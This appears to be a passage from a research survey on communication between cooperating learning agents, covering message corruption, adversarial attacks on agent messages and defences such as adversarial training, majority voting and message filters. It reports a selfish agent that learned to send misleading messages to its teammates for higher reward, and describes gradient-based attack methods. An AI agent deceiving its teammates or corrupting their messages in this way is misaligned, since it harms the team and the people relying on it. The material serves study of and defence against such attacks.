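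The most detailed recent test combines several kinds of replacement. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, studied language models that pass each other internal vectors instead of text. One model works on a problem and sends its vectors to a second, which gives the answer. Zhang and Emu compared the normal message with no message and with one the sender had produced for a different problem. The effect of the channel then splits into two parts:

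(normal − none) = (other problem − none) + (normal − other problem)

The difference in accuracy between agents with a channel and agents without one combines the effect of receiving any message of the usual kind with the effect of receiving the right content. With a small model on arithmetic problems, the channel lowered accuracy by only 1.00 percentage point, which looks like no effect, but messages about other problems lowered it by 6.17 points and the right content recovered 5.17. On competition mathematics, the channel raised accuracy by 15.00 points, of which 8.33 remained when the message was about another problem. Comparing only with silence would have made the whole gain look like the result of communication. The right content added the other 6.67 points, but this estimate comes from only 60 problems and its 95% interval runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points.

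Zhang and Emu also had the receiver write a message to itself, using about as much computation as the sender. On the arithmetic problems, the sender's message did no better than the receiver's own, so there was no sign that a second agent was needed. In Treasure Hunt, the collector could not replace the finder by writing to itself, because it cannot see the ends of the tunnels from the top corridor.

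## What happens when messages are corrupted

The collector in Treasure Hunt went where a fixed symbol indicated, regardless of where the treasure was. An attacker or a faulty channel could therefore send it down the wrong tunnel. Researchers corrupt messages deliberately to learn how much performance a team loses and whether it would have done better without a channel, both of which depend on the kind of corruption.

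### Kinds of corruption

Tests on these tasks use five main kinds of corruption, which differ in what the corrupter knows and how much it may change.

| Kind | What the corrupter knows | What it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Nothing | It removes whole messages |
| Random noise | Nothing about meaning, though some messages may suffer more errors than others | It shifts the numbers in a message or flips some of its bits |
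| Random replacement | Nothing | It swaps the message for an unrelated one |
| Deliberate alteration in transit | Anything from the agents' visible behaviour to their complete networks | It makes changes that range from a small shift to a full rewrite |
| A sender with aims of its own | Its own observations, and what it has learned about how others react | It controls only its own messages, but can send anything |

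Loss is usually the easiest kind of corruption to notice, because a receiver that expects a message can tell when none arrives. But in a team with IC3Net's gate, a lost message looks the same as a teammate's decision to stay silent.

Attacks differ mainly in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the agents' networks and can compute how each agent would react to any change. In a black-box attack, it can only watch what the agents observe, send and do. Ma and Li (2023) study a case in between in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack on Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, where the attacker controls one agent and knows only that agent's network. The attacker works out which changes to incoming messages would most disturb its own agent, then adds the average of those changes to the message that agent sends. With two predators on a 3×3 grid, changing each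 number in a message by at most 0.3 lowered the success rate from 100% to 72.8%.

Tests may also set different limits on the share of messages an attacker can reach, the size of each change, the number of agents that receive altered messages, and the steps at which the attacker can act. Two attacks that alter the same share of messages can therefore do very different amounts of damage.

### False messages in the four tunnels

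In the example with four tunnels, a corrupted channel can be worse than no channel. Suppose the collector always enters the tunnel named in the message first and, if the treasure is not there, searches the other three in any order. With a correct message, it enters only one tunnel. With a false one, it enters the wrong tunnel and then an average of 2 more, for a total of 3. Without a message, it enters 2.5 on average.

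First, let *p* be the probability that a random tunnel number replaces the message. The random number is right a quarter of the time, so following it costs 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.5 tunnels. The average over all messages is

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 2.5 = 1 + 1.5*p*

This is never worse than silence, even if *p* is 1. A lost message gives the same result, because a collector that receives nothing also enters 2.5 tunnels on average.

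An attacker that knows where the treasure is can make sure that every altered message is false. The average is then

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 3 = 1 + 2*p*

which is worse than silence if *p* is above 0.75. The threshold is the same if the collector has time to enter only one tunnel. It then succeeds with probability 1 − *p* if it follows the message and 25% if it picks a tunnel at random.

A collector that knows the message is false does better than one that receives no message. It can rule out the named tunnel and search the other three, which takes 2 tunnels on average. If the collector knows only the probability *p* that the message is false, it should follow the message only when *p* is below 0.75. Above that, the named tunnel is less likely to hold the treasure than any of the others, so the collector should enter it last. It then needs 4 tunnels after a correct message and an average of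 2 after a false one, which gives an average of 4 − 2*p*.

| Attack probability *p* | Lost or randomly replaced | False, collector obeys | False, collector knows *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.38 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.13 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 |

The last column never rises above 2.5. At *p* = 0.75, if the attacker picks evenly among the wrong tunnels, the message is equally likely to name any tunnel, wherever the treasure is. The message then carries no information, which is the most harm the attacker can do to a collector that knows how often messages are false. A collector does worse with false messages than with no messages only if it trusts them too much.

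Loss and random replacement are equally harmful only if the finder sends a single message. Suppose *p* is 0.5 and the finder sends the tunnel number twice. With loss, any message that arrives is correct, and both are lost only a quarter of the time, so the average number of tunnels tried falls from 1.75 to 1.38. With random replacement, the average falls only to 1.56, because the two messages may disagree and the collector may have to try both tunnel numbers.

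### A selfish agent that learns to lie

The attacker in the tunnel example lies by assumption. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) tested whether an agent would learn to lie if lying could increase its reward.

The three tasks take place on grids, where each agent sees only its surroundings and exchanges vectors with agents in range. In the first, six agents have to cover a whole map, and an agent earns a reward for entering a cell that no agent has visited. In the second, only new cells in the right half of the map earn a reward. In the third, 16 agents have to reach their own goals without blocking each other, since a cell holds only one agent.

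Blumenkamp and Prorok first trained a cooperative team. They then replaced one member with an agent that learned to maximise only its own reward, while keeping the others' networks fixed. Gradients passed through the communication channel, so the selfish agent could learn how changing its messages would alter the others' moves. Finally, they retrained the cooperative agents with the selfish agent present. The table gives the cooperative agents' average reward.

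| Task | Team with messages | Team without messages | Selfish agent sends messages | Selfish agent cannot send | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 67.1 | 63.2 | 45.6 | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| Coverage of the right half | 52.9 | 38.9 | 34.8 | 47.5 | 50.8 |
| Path planning | 29.1 | 22.4 | 8.9 | 28.0 | 27.1 |

When the selfish agent sent messages, the other agents earned less reward in every task than a team that had never had a communication channel. The difference is clear in path planning, but small compared with the variation between episodes in the task where only the right half counts. Part of the loss might come from the selfish agent's moves, because the silent team had no selfish member. A team whose selfish agent cannot send messages is a fairer comparison. In path planning, such an agent barely reduced the others' reward, so nearly all the damage there came from the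 messages.

When it could send messages, the selfish agent's own reward was 128% higher in the first task, 229% higher in the second and 112% higher in the third.

A single liar among 16 agents sends only about 6% of the messages, far below the 75% at which false messages become worse than no messages in the tunnels. The two cases are not directly comparable, because the selfish agent had learned which messages moved the others in its favour, rather than sending wrong information at random moments, and the others had trained only with honest teammates.

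To find out what the messages contained, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to reconstruct an agent's observation from an honest message. The network worked much less well on the selfish agent's messages. This alone shows only that the selfish agent used a different code. But Blumenkamp and Prorok also examined the other agents' estimates of which cells the team had covered, and found that the selfish agent's messages made these estimates wrong.

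The selfish agent's reward did not favour deception in itself. On a map with separate areas, where the agents did not compete for the same cells, its messages did not affect any agent's reward. This fits how IC3Net's competitive predators stopped sending messages once they reached the prey. Those predators could only share their internal state or stay silent, whereas the selfish agent could learn to send misleading messages.

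Retraining restored most of the cooperative agents' reward. The selfish agent then earned less on average than when it could not send messages at all, although its results varied widely. The cooperative agents were like the collector that knows it will hear a lie. This advantage may not last if the liar can adapt too, and Blumenkamp and Prorok leave training both sides together to future work. In the tunnels, a liar that could adapt would mix true and false numbers until the message carried no information.

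### Three tasks under the same attacks

Yu and colleagues ran their tests on Treasure Hunt, Predator Prey and Food Collector. In Food Collector, five agents search a 1×1 field, each for its own food. An agent that sees another's food broadcasts the food's coordinates. The designers fixed this protocol in advance, whereas in the other two tasks the agents learn what messages to send.

At every step, the attacker alters each message with probability *p*, and the receivers do not know which ones it has altered. Messages are vectors of numbers between −1 and 1. Yu and colleagues tested four attacks:

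- **Gaussian noise** adds a random value with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every number in the message.
- **A Monte Carlo attack** draws ten random messages and delivers the most harmful one.
- **The fast gradient sign method** computes which direction of change would do most harm and shifts each number by 1 in that direction.
- **Projected gradient descent** makes five shifts of 0.3 and recomputes the direction each time.

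The last three are adversarial, since the attacker chooses the change to make the receivers less likely to take their best action. Yu and colleagues define the best action as the one an agent would most likely have taken without the attack. The attacker may in principle change a message without limit, but one of the two gradient methods moves each number by 1 and the other by at most 1.5, in a range that is 2 wide.

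Yu and colleagues trained five teams with different random seeds for each combination of task and system, and ran 500 test episodes for each setting. They measured how many steps a team needed to finish. The undefended system was TarMAC, which has no mechanism for rejecting false messages.

Gaussian noise did less damage than the adversarial attacks. It affected undefended teams most in Treasure Hunt and least in Predator Prey, the same order in which Yu and colleagues rank the three tasks by the importance of communication.

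### Does noise measure the importance of messages?

The ranking fits the rules of the tasks, but the damage from noise depends on both how much the team gains from its messages and how much of that gain the noise destroys. A task could therefore rank high because its messages matter a lot or because the agents' message code is fragile.

Suppose the finder tells the collector which of four tunnels to enter by sending a single number, −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1, and the collector picks the tunnel whose number is closest to what it receives. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added to each number, the collector misreads about 38% of messages and enters 1.76 tunnels on average. If the finder instead sends two numbers, each −1 or 1, the collector misreads only about 4.5% of messages under the same noise and enters 1.09 tunnels on average.

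Communication is equally important in both cases, because the communication gap is 1.5 tunnels with either code. Noise removes half of that benefit with the first code and 6% with the second. Judging the importance of messages by the damage from noise would therefore make them seem about eight times as important in the first case.

This problem affects Yu and colleagues' comparison because the tasks use different codes. In Food Collector, the designers chose plain coordinates, which noise can easily corrupt. Even if the coordinates are scaled to fill the range from −1 to 1, noise of 0.5 typically moves the reported position by a quarter of the field along each axis. An agent that went to the position in a single noisy report would see the food only about 27% of the time. A learned code might spread the same information over many numbers and be less affected.

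Predator Prey may also suffer less from noise because several agents can report the same information. Once two or three predators have reached the prey, their messages all contain its position, and independent errors partly cancel out. In Treasure Hunt, by contrast, only one agent starts with the coordinates of each treasure. Repeated reports make a team less sensitive to noise, but the information they contain is just as important.

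Random noise can do almost no damage in a task where well-chosen changes do a lot. In *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker to flip bits in messages after watching a team's observations, messages and actions. In a version of Predator Prey with limited sight, random flips hardly changed the reward, however many bits they affected, while the attacker's flips lowered it considerably. Wu and colleagues explain that the predators also use their own observations, so random errors do not confuse them much. By Yu and colleagues' reasoning, messages would be unimportant in this task. The predators clearly reacted to them, but that alone doesn't show that they needed them.

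Training a team without a channel would help to settle the question. If *S* is the number of steps a team needs, the share of the benefit that noise destroys is

(*S*<sub>noisy</sub> − *S*<sub>clean</sub>) / (*S*<sub>silent</sub> − *S*<sub>clean</sub>)

The denominator measures how much the trained team gains from messages, and the whole fraction measures how much of that gain is lost when the messages are corrupted. A value above 1 means that corrupted messages are worse than silence. Yu and colleagues have no silent team, so they have only the two figures in the numerator. Their noise test therefore cannot confirm their ranking, though the ranking may well be right.

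### Learning through a noisy channel

In Yu and colleagues' tests, undefended agents train on a clean channel and receive corrupted messages only afterwards. Agents trained on a noisy channel may learn a code that tolerates the noise, but the noise also makes learning harder. Methods like DIAL need the gradient of the received message with respect to the sent message. If a channel corrupts some messages more often than others, changing the message also changes the likely error, and computing that effect requires a model of the channel.

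Freed and colleagues get around this by hiding the message from the channel. Their method for clean channels already gives both agents the same sequence of small random offsets. For noisy channels, it adds a shared random relabelling, which they call encryption. Each number in a message goes through these steps:

1. The sender produces a point on a circle instead of a number on a line, so that there are no endpoints to treat differently.
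2. It rotates the point by the shared random offset and rounds it to one of, for example, 16 equal sectors.
3. It replaces the sector's label with another, according to a random one-to-one list that the receiver also has.
4. The channel carries the new label and may corrupt it.
5. The receiver looks up the original label in the list, takes the centre of that sector and reverses the rotation.

The relabelling makes the errors independent of the message. The channel may still corrupt some labels more often than others, but any sector may have been given any label. If the channel changes a label, the receiver ends up in one of the other 15 sectors, each equally likely. Freed and colleagues show that the received point *ẑ* is then the original point *z* rotated by a random angle *e*:

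*ẑ* = *R*(*e*) *z*

The angle is small if the label arrives intact and can be anything outside that small range otherwise. The angle's distribution doesn't depend on *z*, so the gradient of *ẑ* with respect to *z* is the rotation *R*(*e*) regardless of the noise.

An attacker that altered labels in transit without knowing the list could spoil a message, but could not choose what the receiver would read instead. In the tunnels, it could send the collector to a wrong tunnel, but not to one it chose. An attacker that controlled the sender would have the list and could send any false message it chose.

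Freed and colleagues tested the method with noise that flips 0s twice as often as 1s. In their task with hidden goals, each 0 had a 10% chance of flipping and each 1 had a 5% chance. At these rates, about 27% of the ten numbers in a message arrive wrong, and only about 4% of messages arrive intact. Agents still learned the task, but more slowly and with worse final results than on a clean channel. Agents that learned messages by trial and error, as in RIAL, failed completely. Freed and colleagues think the noise made the results of these agents' trials too variable to learn from.

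The method did not work in the search task, even though the noise there was only a fifth as strong. Learning was unstable for both types of agent, and Freed and colleagues suggest that further tuning might help. The tasks' structure may also be partly responsible. With hidden goals, the sender knows the goal from the start and repeats it at every step, using 40 bits for 6.6 bits of information, which leaves the code a lot of room for redundancy. In the search task, the agents must first find something worth reporting. They also have memory, so a false report could affect many later moves.

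The noisy-channel tests compare the method only with trial-and-error learning and, in the search task, with a team that has no channel. They do not include the method without relabelling, so it is unclear how much the relabelling contributes.

Freed and colleagues also propose adding a code that lets the receiver detect errors and ignore the affected messages, so a corrupted message would have the same effect as a lost one. In the tunnels, a receiver that ignores a false message searches an average of 2.5 tunnels instead of 3, and the finder could send the number again.

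### Which message, which agent and when

In most attacks, the attacker picks its targets at random or in advance. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) studies how much more damage an attacker can do by choosing which agent to mislead, which of that agent's incoming messages to change, and when. The attacker knows the agents' networks. At each step it attacks, it can change a limited number of messages to a single agent, and each change has a maximum size. It tries to change as little as possible to avoid detection.

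The attacker makes all three choices with one measure. For agent *i* and the message it receives from agent *j*, the measure is

*P*(*i*, *j*) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> | ∂*L* / ∂*m<sub>j,k</sub>* |

where *m<sub>j,k</sub>* is the *k*-th number in the message and *L* is a function that expresses the attacker's aim. A high value means that a small change to the message would have a large effect on that aim. The attacker picks the messages with the highest values, targets the agent whose selected messages have the highest total, and attacks only when that total is above a threshold.

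Standen and colleagues also question the usual aim of making the agent choose any action other than its best one. A predator whose prey is up and to the left can move up first or left first and arrive at the same time. An attack that switches the predator's first move from up to left succeeds by the usual definition but does not delay the predator. The attacks that Yu and colleagues use have the same weakness, so their results do not show the worst an attacker could do.

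Standen and colleagues therefore tested two other aims. The first was to push the agent towards the action it rates worst, which does the most harm if it works but may be hard to achieve. The second was to favour actions in proportion to how far below its best action the agent rates them, which does less harm but is more likely to succeed.

The tests covered 30 scenarios based on a navigation task, two versions of Predator Prey and two of Traffic Junction. The agents either shared their full observations or used messages learned with RIAL. The new attack did more damage than any of the older attacks in half of the scenarios, where it was on average 42% more effective. That average excludes the scenarios where another attack did better, so it is not the method's overall advantage. The new attack tended to work best in complex environments, when it could attack often, and against agents that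 shared full observations.

Choosing messages by the measure gave the most consistent benefit. When Standen and colleagues changed only this part of the attack, it did about as well as random choice or better in almost every scenario. The new aims helped in most environments, but not in the version of Predator Prey they call orthogonal.

Some teams did better under attack than without it. Standen and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents were not as well trained as the method assumes. The attacker relies on the agents' own estimates of how good each action is, so if those estimates are wrong, pushing an agent towards the action it rates worst may help it. A team may also do badly because its agents repeat the same useless moves, and a corrupted message could break the pattern. Judging a channel's value from the damage an attack does is therefore risky, because a team that gains nothing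 from corruption can score about the same as a badly trained one.

### Robustness to one disturbance and not another

Each of these tests uses a few types of corruption, so it matters whether a team that withstands one type will also withstand others. The largest study of this question, *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025), gives reason for caution, although it did not corrupt messages. It applied 13 kinds of disturbance to agents' observations, their actions or the environment. Its 82,620 experiments covered 18 tasks, which included controlling robot hands, drones, traffic lights and the voltage in a power grid.

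Teams that withstood one kind of disturbance did not reliably withstand others. A team could cope with errors in its actions but fail when its observations were wrong. Robustness to small disturbances that affected all agents also didn't carry over to a larger one that affected a single agent. The study does not test whether messages behave like observations, but they could well do so, because an agent bases its actions on both. If they do, a team that tolerates a little noise in every message may still fail when an attacker rewrites the messages to one agent.

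A team's normal score was a useful guide to its score under disturbance only when the disturbance was mild, and the correlation weakened as disturbances became more severe. Li, Mao and colleagues distinguish robustness, which is how well a team performs during a disturbance, from resilience, which is how well it recovers afterwards. A robust team of predators would find the prey while false messages keep arriving, and a resilient one would find it after the messages have stopped but have already led the team into the wrong corner. The researchers measured resilience by starting new episodes from the states in which disturbed teams had ended up. Robustness and resilience were only weakly related under severe disturbances.

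In 9 of the 18 tasks, training settings such as learning rate and network type affected the results more than the choice of learning algorithm did. Choosing the best settings for each task raised robustness by about 35% on average. This figure probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because Li, Mao and colleagues chose the settings based partly on the same robustness scores.

One of these settings is whether agents share a network. Agents in Predator Prey usually do, which speeds up training. Sharing lowered robustness on average across the 18 tasks, and Li, Mao and colleagues suggest that agents with the same policy are more vulnerable when a disturbance affects their teammates. In a further analysis, sharing helped when the agents were all alike, as predators are. If an experiment compares two communication systems under attack, a difference between them could therefore come from their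 training settings, unless both use the same settings or have been tuned equally well.

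## Why private information makes messages hard to check

In the example with four tunnels, false messages did the most harm to a collector that trusted them too much. A collector that could recognise false messages would lose much less, but there is reason to think that recognising them is hardest in the tasks where agents need messages most. The argument has two premises:

1. A message is valuable to the extent that it tells the receiver something it needs and does not know.
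2. The receiver can check the content of a message only against what it does know.

The more a message adds to the receiver's knowledge, the less the receiver has to check it against. Yu and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why agents can't simply find and discard false messages. Messages contain information that is new to the receiver, so the receiver can't judge accurately whether to trust a message completely or ignore it.

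Bayes' rule makes the argument more exact. Suppose an attacker makes each message false with probability *p*, and a receiver that already knows *K* gets message *m*. The odds that the message is false are

P(false | *m*, *K*) / P(true | *m*, *K*) = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [P(*m* | false, *K*) / P(*m* | true, *K*)]

The last fraction compares how likely a false message and a true one are to have this content, given what the receiver knows. If *K* is unrelated to the content, and false messages name each possibility as often as true ones do, the fraction is 1. The receiver then learns nothing about whether the message is false by reading it.

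The tunnels illustrate both premises. Suppose the collector has searched some of the four tunnels without finding the treasure, and a false message names one of the three wrong tunnels at random. The collector recognises the message as false if it names one of the searched tunnels.

| Tunnels already searched | Further tunnels a true message saves | False messages the collector recognises |
|---|---|---|
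| 0 | 1.5 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 3 | 0 | 100% |

Once a collector can recognise every false message, it no longer needs a true one. An attacker that knows where the collector has been does even better than the table indicates, because it can name a wrong tunnel the collector hasn't searched, as long as one is left.

The second premise is about a message's content, but a corrupted message can also have the wrong form. If the finder only sends −1 or 1, a collector that receives 0.2 can detect that something has changed the message, even without any information about the treasure. An attacker can avoid this by sending a value that the finder could have sent.

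### Other ways to check a message

Agents can often check part of a message against what they already know. In an example from Yu and colleagues, an agent hears that the target is at (1, 1) after it has searched that cell and found nothing. The more an agent has seen, the more often it can catch a false report this way. On the 10×10 grid of Predator Prey, a predator with vision 1 has seen at most 39 of the 100 cells after ten of its 40 moves, so it could recognise at most 39% of false reports that name a random cell.

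A receiver can check a message by comparing it with messages from other senders, even without any knowledge of its own. Suppose three finders see the treasure and each sends the tunnel number to a collector that knows nothing. If an attacker alters each message with probability 0.25 and makes all the altered ones name the same wrong tunnel, the majority is wrong in about 16% of cases, compared with 25% for a single message. The task depends on communication as much as before, but the messages are easier to check. The original argument is therefore too broad, because this check is missing only when a single sender has the information.

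A receiver can also compare a sender's messages over time. If an attacker alters each of a finder's reports independently, the reports will start to contradict each other, but an attacker that controls the finder can repeat the same lie. The collector in the original Treasure Hunt can still build a record of the finder's accuracy, since it fetches one treasure after another and learns after each trip whether the report was true. In Predator Prey, the prey stays in one place for the whole episode, so the first false report may mislead the other predators before they have any record of the sender's accuracy.

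*BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) tests this kind of long-term monitoring on teams that control traffic signals. The system looks for faulty agents using patterns in their behaviour and statistics on how much the team's learned communication relies on them. On a grid of 25 agents, when an attack flipped observations at a rate of 10%, it reached an AUC of 0.843, which means it rated a randomly chosen faulty agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one about 84% of the time. On a grid of 100 agents, the AUC was 0.982 under two other attacks. The system diagnoses agents after the fact, and Murimi stresses that detecting a faulty agent is separate from limiting the harm it does.

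Another objection is that the receiver will find out on arrival whether the message was true. With *n* tunnels, a collector without a message enters (*n* + 1) / 2 on average, and one that follows a false message enters 1 + *n* / 2. A false message therefore adds only half a tunnel to the average, however many tunnels there are, while a true one saves (*n* − 1) / 2. With 16 tunnels, the collector should follow messages it can't check unless more than 15 in 16 are false. Following unchecked messages makes sense here because entering a wrong tunnel only wastes time. In Traffic Junction, a car that receives a false report of a clear road may not discover the error until it collides with another car.

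A digital signature can prove who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that its content is true. Yu and colleagues' attacks all change messages in transit, so signatures would let receivers discard every altered message, and an attack would do no more harm than losing the message. But Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* that even on an encrypted channel, an attacker could hack an agent and change its messages before it sends them. Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish agent could also have signed all its misleading messages.

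A report is therefore hardest to check when it comes from a single sender that may be compromised and the receiver can't easily test it. The version of Treasure Hunt with five treasures comes close to this case, because each agent is the only one that knows where its treasure is, and a teammate can check only by going there.

### Training under attack

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which an attacker alters messages while the agents are still learning. The agents learn to act well despite the attacks, without having to identify which messages are false. Yu and colleagues found that teams trained this way needed fewer steps than undefended TarMAC teams under strong attacks, but slightly more when there was no attack.

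The tunnel example suggests why training with false messages can make an agent perform worse when messages are true. A collector trained with 90% false messages would learn to enter the named tunnel last. If it then received only true messages, it would enter all four tunnels every time. It has learned how much to trust messages on average, and that level of trust is wrong when the attack changes.

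Sun and colleagues had less success with adversarial training. They trained agents against an attacker that learned to rewrite two of the messages an agent received, but under attack these agents did no better than undefended ones. Sun and colleagues think this kind of training cannot prepare an agent for arbitrary changes to several messages. Their result doesn't necessarily conflict with Yu and colleagues', because their attacker learned over whole episodes how to reduce its victim's reward, whereas the attackers in Yu and colleagues' tests only tried to spoil the next action.

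A team trained against one attacker may also learn to resist only that attacker. *Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents MA3C, a system that trains the team against a changing population of 20 attackers. Each attacker has one network for every agent in the team, and each network alters the messages its agent sends. An attacker's reward rises as the team's reward falls.

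In every round, Yuan and colleagues train a quarter of the attackers further and compare each resulting attacker with the most similar one in the population. They measure similarity by how the team behaves under each attack. If the new attacker is different enough, it replaces the oldest one in the population. Otherwise, they keep only the stronger of the two they compared. The team then trains against attackers drawn at random from the population.

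Yuan and colleagues tested MA3C on Traffic Junction, two StarCraft maps, Hallway and a new task called Gold Panner, but not on Predator Prey or Treasure Hunt. In Hallway, agents must reach a goal at the same moment. In Gold Panner, three agents start in different regions of a grid, one of them within sight of some gold, and all three must gather at the gold to load it. As in Treasure Hunt, one agent has information that the others need. The table gives Yuan and colleagues' success rates, in percent, on grids with four and nine regions, against attackers that were new to the teams.

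| Training | 4 regions, no attack | 4 regions, attack | 9 regions, no attack | 9 regions, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 88 | 38 | 82 | 30 |
| Random noise | 88 | 41 | 85 | 48 |
| One attacker and its earlier versions | 86 | 81 | 82 | 76 |
| Population without the similarity rule | 86 | 68 | 81 | 71 |
| MA3C | 87 | 81 | 82 | 76 |

Training against learned attackers greatly improved performance under attack and barely reduced it when there was no attack. In this task, though, training against a single attacker and its earlier versions worked as well as training against the whole population. MA3C had a clearer advantage on a StarCraft map where one unit finds the enemy and two others fight. It won 67% of battles under attack, compared with 28% for teams trained against a single attacker. One of the attackers on this map had learned to send the two fighting units to a false enemy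 location.

In Gold Panner, MA3C teams did well under attack even though only one agent could see the gold at the start. This probably doesn't contradict the argument about private information, because Yuan and colleagues limit how much an attacker can change a message. They consider robustness almost impossible without such a limit. A partly changed message still contains some of the truth, and the agents can learn to read it. In further tests, all the systems did worse as the limit rose.

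Training MA3C is also slow. On the smaller Gold Panner grid, it took just over five days, compared with about nine hours for an undefended team and 30 hours for training against a single attacker.

### Acting on the majority

Sun and colleagues' defence, the Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), uses the overlap between what different senders know. An agent first learns to act on a random subset of *k* messages. When attacks are possible, it works out which action it would take for every subset of that size and chooses the most common one. For continuous actions, such as a speed and direction, it takes the median of each component.

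AME comes with a guarantee for teams of *N* agents in which an attacker rewrites up to *c* of the *N* − 1 messages an agent receives. The number of subsets that contain at least one rewritten message is

C(*N* − 1, *k*) − C(*N* − 1 − *c*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If an action gets more votes than this, at least one clean subset must have supported it. With nine agents, two rewritten messages and *k* = 2, there are 28 pairs of messages, of which 13 contain a rewritten one. An action with 14 votes or more is therefore one that the agent might have chosen without the attack, whatever the attacker wrote.

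Larger subsets contain more information but are more likely to include a rewritten message. For continuous actions, the guarantee requires more than half of the subsets to be clean. If two of eight messages are rewritten, 15 of the 28 subsets are clean with *k* = 2, but only 20 of 56 are with *k* = 3. The guarantee can hold for some *k* only if fewer than half of the messages are rewritten.

Sun and colleagues tested AME in a version of Food Collector with nine agents and in a task where ten distributors manage their stocks. When one or two messages were attacked, AME's rewards stayed close to those it earned without an attack. Undefended agents sometimes did worse than agents that could not communicate at all. AME suits the distributor task well because all the distributors observe samples of the same customer demand, so any few of their messages contain similar information.

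The guarantee is much weaker when one sender has information that nobody else has. If only one of eight incoming messages gives the treasure's location, only 7 of the 28 possible pairs of messages contain it. The other 21 pairs give the agent no reason to stop searching, so the majority vote is likely to favor further searching even without an attack. AME guarantees a reward no lower than the worst the agent would get from clean subsets, and the worst subsets leave out the only useful message. The guarantee may therefore ensure only that an agent receiving false reports does no worse than one that hears nothing useful.

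Yu and colleagues observed this drawback in their tests. AME gave some protection against attacks but performed poorly without them, which they attribute to its reliance on consensus. AME's main assumption is that fewer than half of the messages an agent receives are false, and their attacks often break it. Each of their five agents receives four messages, so the assumption holds only if the attacker alters at most one. The chance of this is 65% if the attacker alters each message with probability 0.3, and 31% if the probability is 0.5. AME's failures at high attack probabilities are therefore weak evidence against its guarantee, but this can't explain its poor results without attacks.

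The clearest evidence comes from Gold Panner. Without any attack, AME teams succeeded in 23% of episodes on the smaller grid and in none on the larger one, while undefended teams succeeded in 88% and 82%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that some channels are vital in this task and that AME's subsets can miss them. With three agents, each receives only two messages, too few for the guarantee to hold if even one is false. In Hallway, by contrast, AME teams did about as well as undefended ones when there was no attack.

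Training can sometimes make teams rely less on a few channels. An adversary can learn which channels matter most and block them during training, which forces the agents to find other ways to share what they know. This can help in Predator Prey, where several agents may have seen the prey or can pass on a teammate's report. But in Treasure Hunt, this training can't give a second agent a view of the treasure. Teammates could repeat the finder's report to the collector, but if the report was false, the copies would only make it look better supported.

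### Repairing messages

In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) try to restore the original message with a two-part filter. A detector estimates the probability that a message is malicious, and a reconstructor converts suspicious messages into what the sender would have sent. The filter is trained using the true messages and labels that identify the malicious ones, but afterwards it has to work only from the messages it receives.

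In one test, Xue and colleagues used a version of Predator Prey in which three predators hunt six moving prey on a 7×7 grid, and at least two predators must catch a prey together. They trained an attacker to control one predator's messages in a trained CommNet team and reduce the team's reward. The reward fell by 40% when failed catches carried no penalty and by 33% when the penalty was 0.5. With the filter, the reward returned almost to its original level.

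The filter also helped TarMAC teams in Traffic Junction. On the easy level, the attack reduced success from 99.9% to 87.2%, and the filter raised it to 96.4%. On the hard level, the attack reduced success from 94.9% to 88.8%, and the filter raised it to 93.2%, though the last two results varied widely between runs.

A fixed filter is vulnerable to an attacker that adapts to it. When Xue and colleagues stopped training the filter and trained the attacker again, the predators' reward fell by about 30% without the penalty and 20% with it. They therefore treat attack and defence as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Their method, R-MACRL, repeats these steps:

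1. It tests every attacker found so far against every filter found so far.
2. It calculates how often each side should use each of its options so that neither could gain by changing its mix.
3. It trains a new attacker against the mix of filters, and a new filter against the mix of attackers, and adds both to the collection.

In Predator Prey, R-MACRL raised the expected reward under attack compared with a single filter, from 40.74 to 41.75 (about 2%) without the penalty and from 31.91 to 35.38 (about 11%) with it. These gains are modest, but the filter no longer depends on the attacker keeping to one strategy.

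Yu and colleagues object that a useful message must contain something the receiver doesn't know, so if an attacker replaces that content, the receiver has no way to recover it. Xue and colleagues' results are compatible with this objection, because their attacker is penalized for moving a message far from the original. If the finder uses the one-number code for the tunnels (−1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1), a filter could learn to restore 0.45 to 1/3. But if the attacker changes 1/3 to −1, the result is a normal message about another tunnel.

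Xue and colleagues also replaced the reconstructor with a generator of random messages, and the team of agents then failed to recover. This shows that what replaces a suspicious message matters, but random messages can themselves do harm. Comparing the reconstructor with deleting suspicious messages would have shown more clearly how much recovering their content helps.

### Weighing a message against what the agent has seen

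Yu and colleagues' defence, ADMAC, lowers the influence of doubtful messages without removing them. The agent first gives every possible action a score based on its own observations. Each message then adds its own scores, multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1:

*v<sub>i</sub>* = *b*(*h<sub>i</sub>*) + Σ<sub>*j*≠*i*</sub> *w<sub>ij</sub>* · *u*(*o<sub>i</sub>*, *m<sub>j</sub>*)

Here *h<sub>i</sub>* is agent *i*'s memory, *o<sub>i</sub>* its current observation and *m<sub>j</sub>* the message from agent *j*. The function *b* gives the agent's own scores for the actions, *u* gives the scores that a message adds, and *w<sub>ij</sub>* is the estimated reliability of the message. The probability of each action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its total score.

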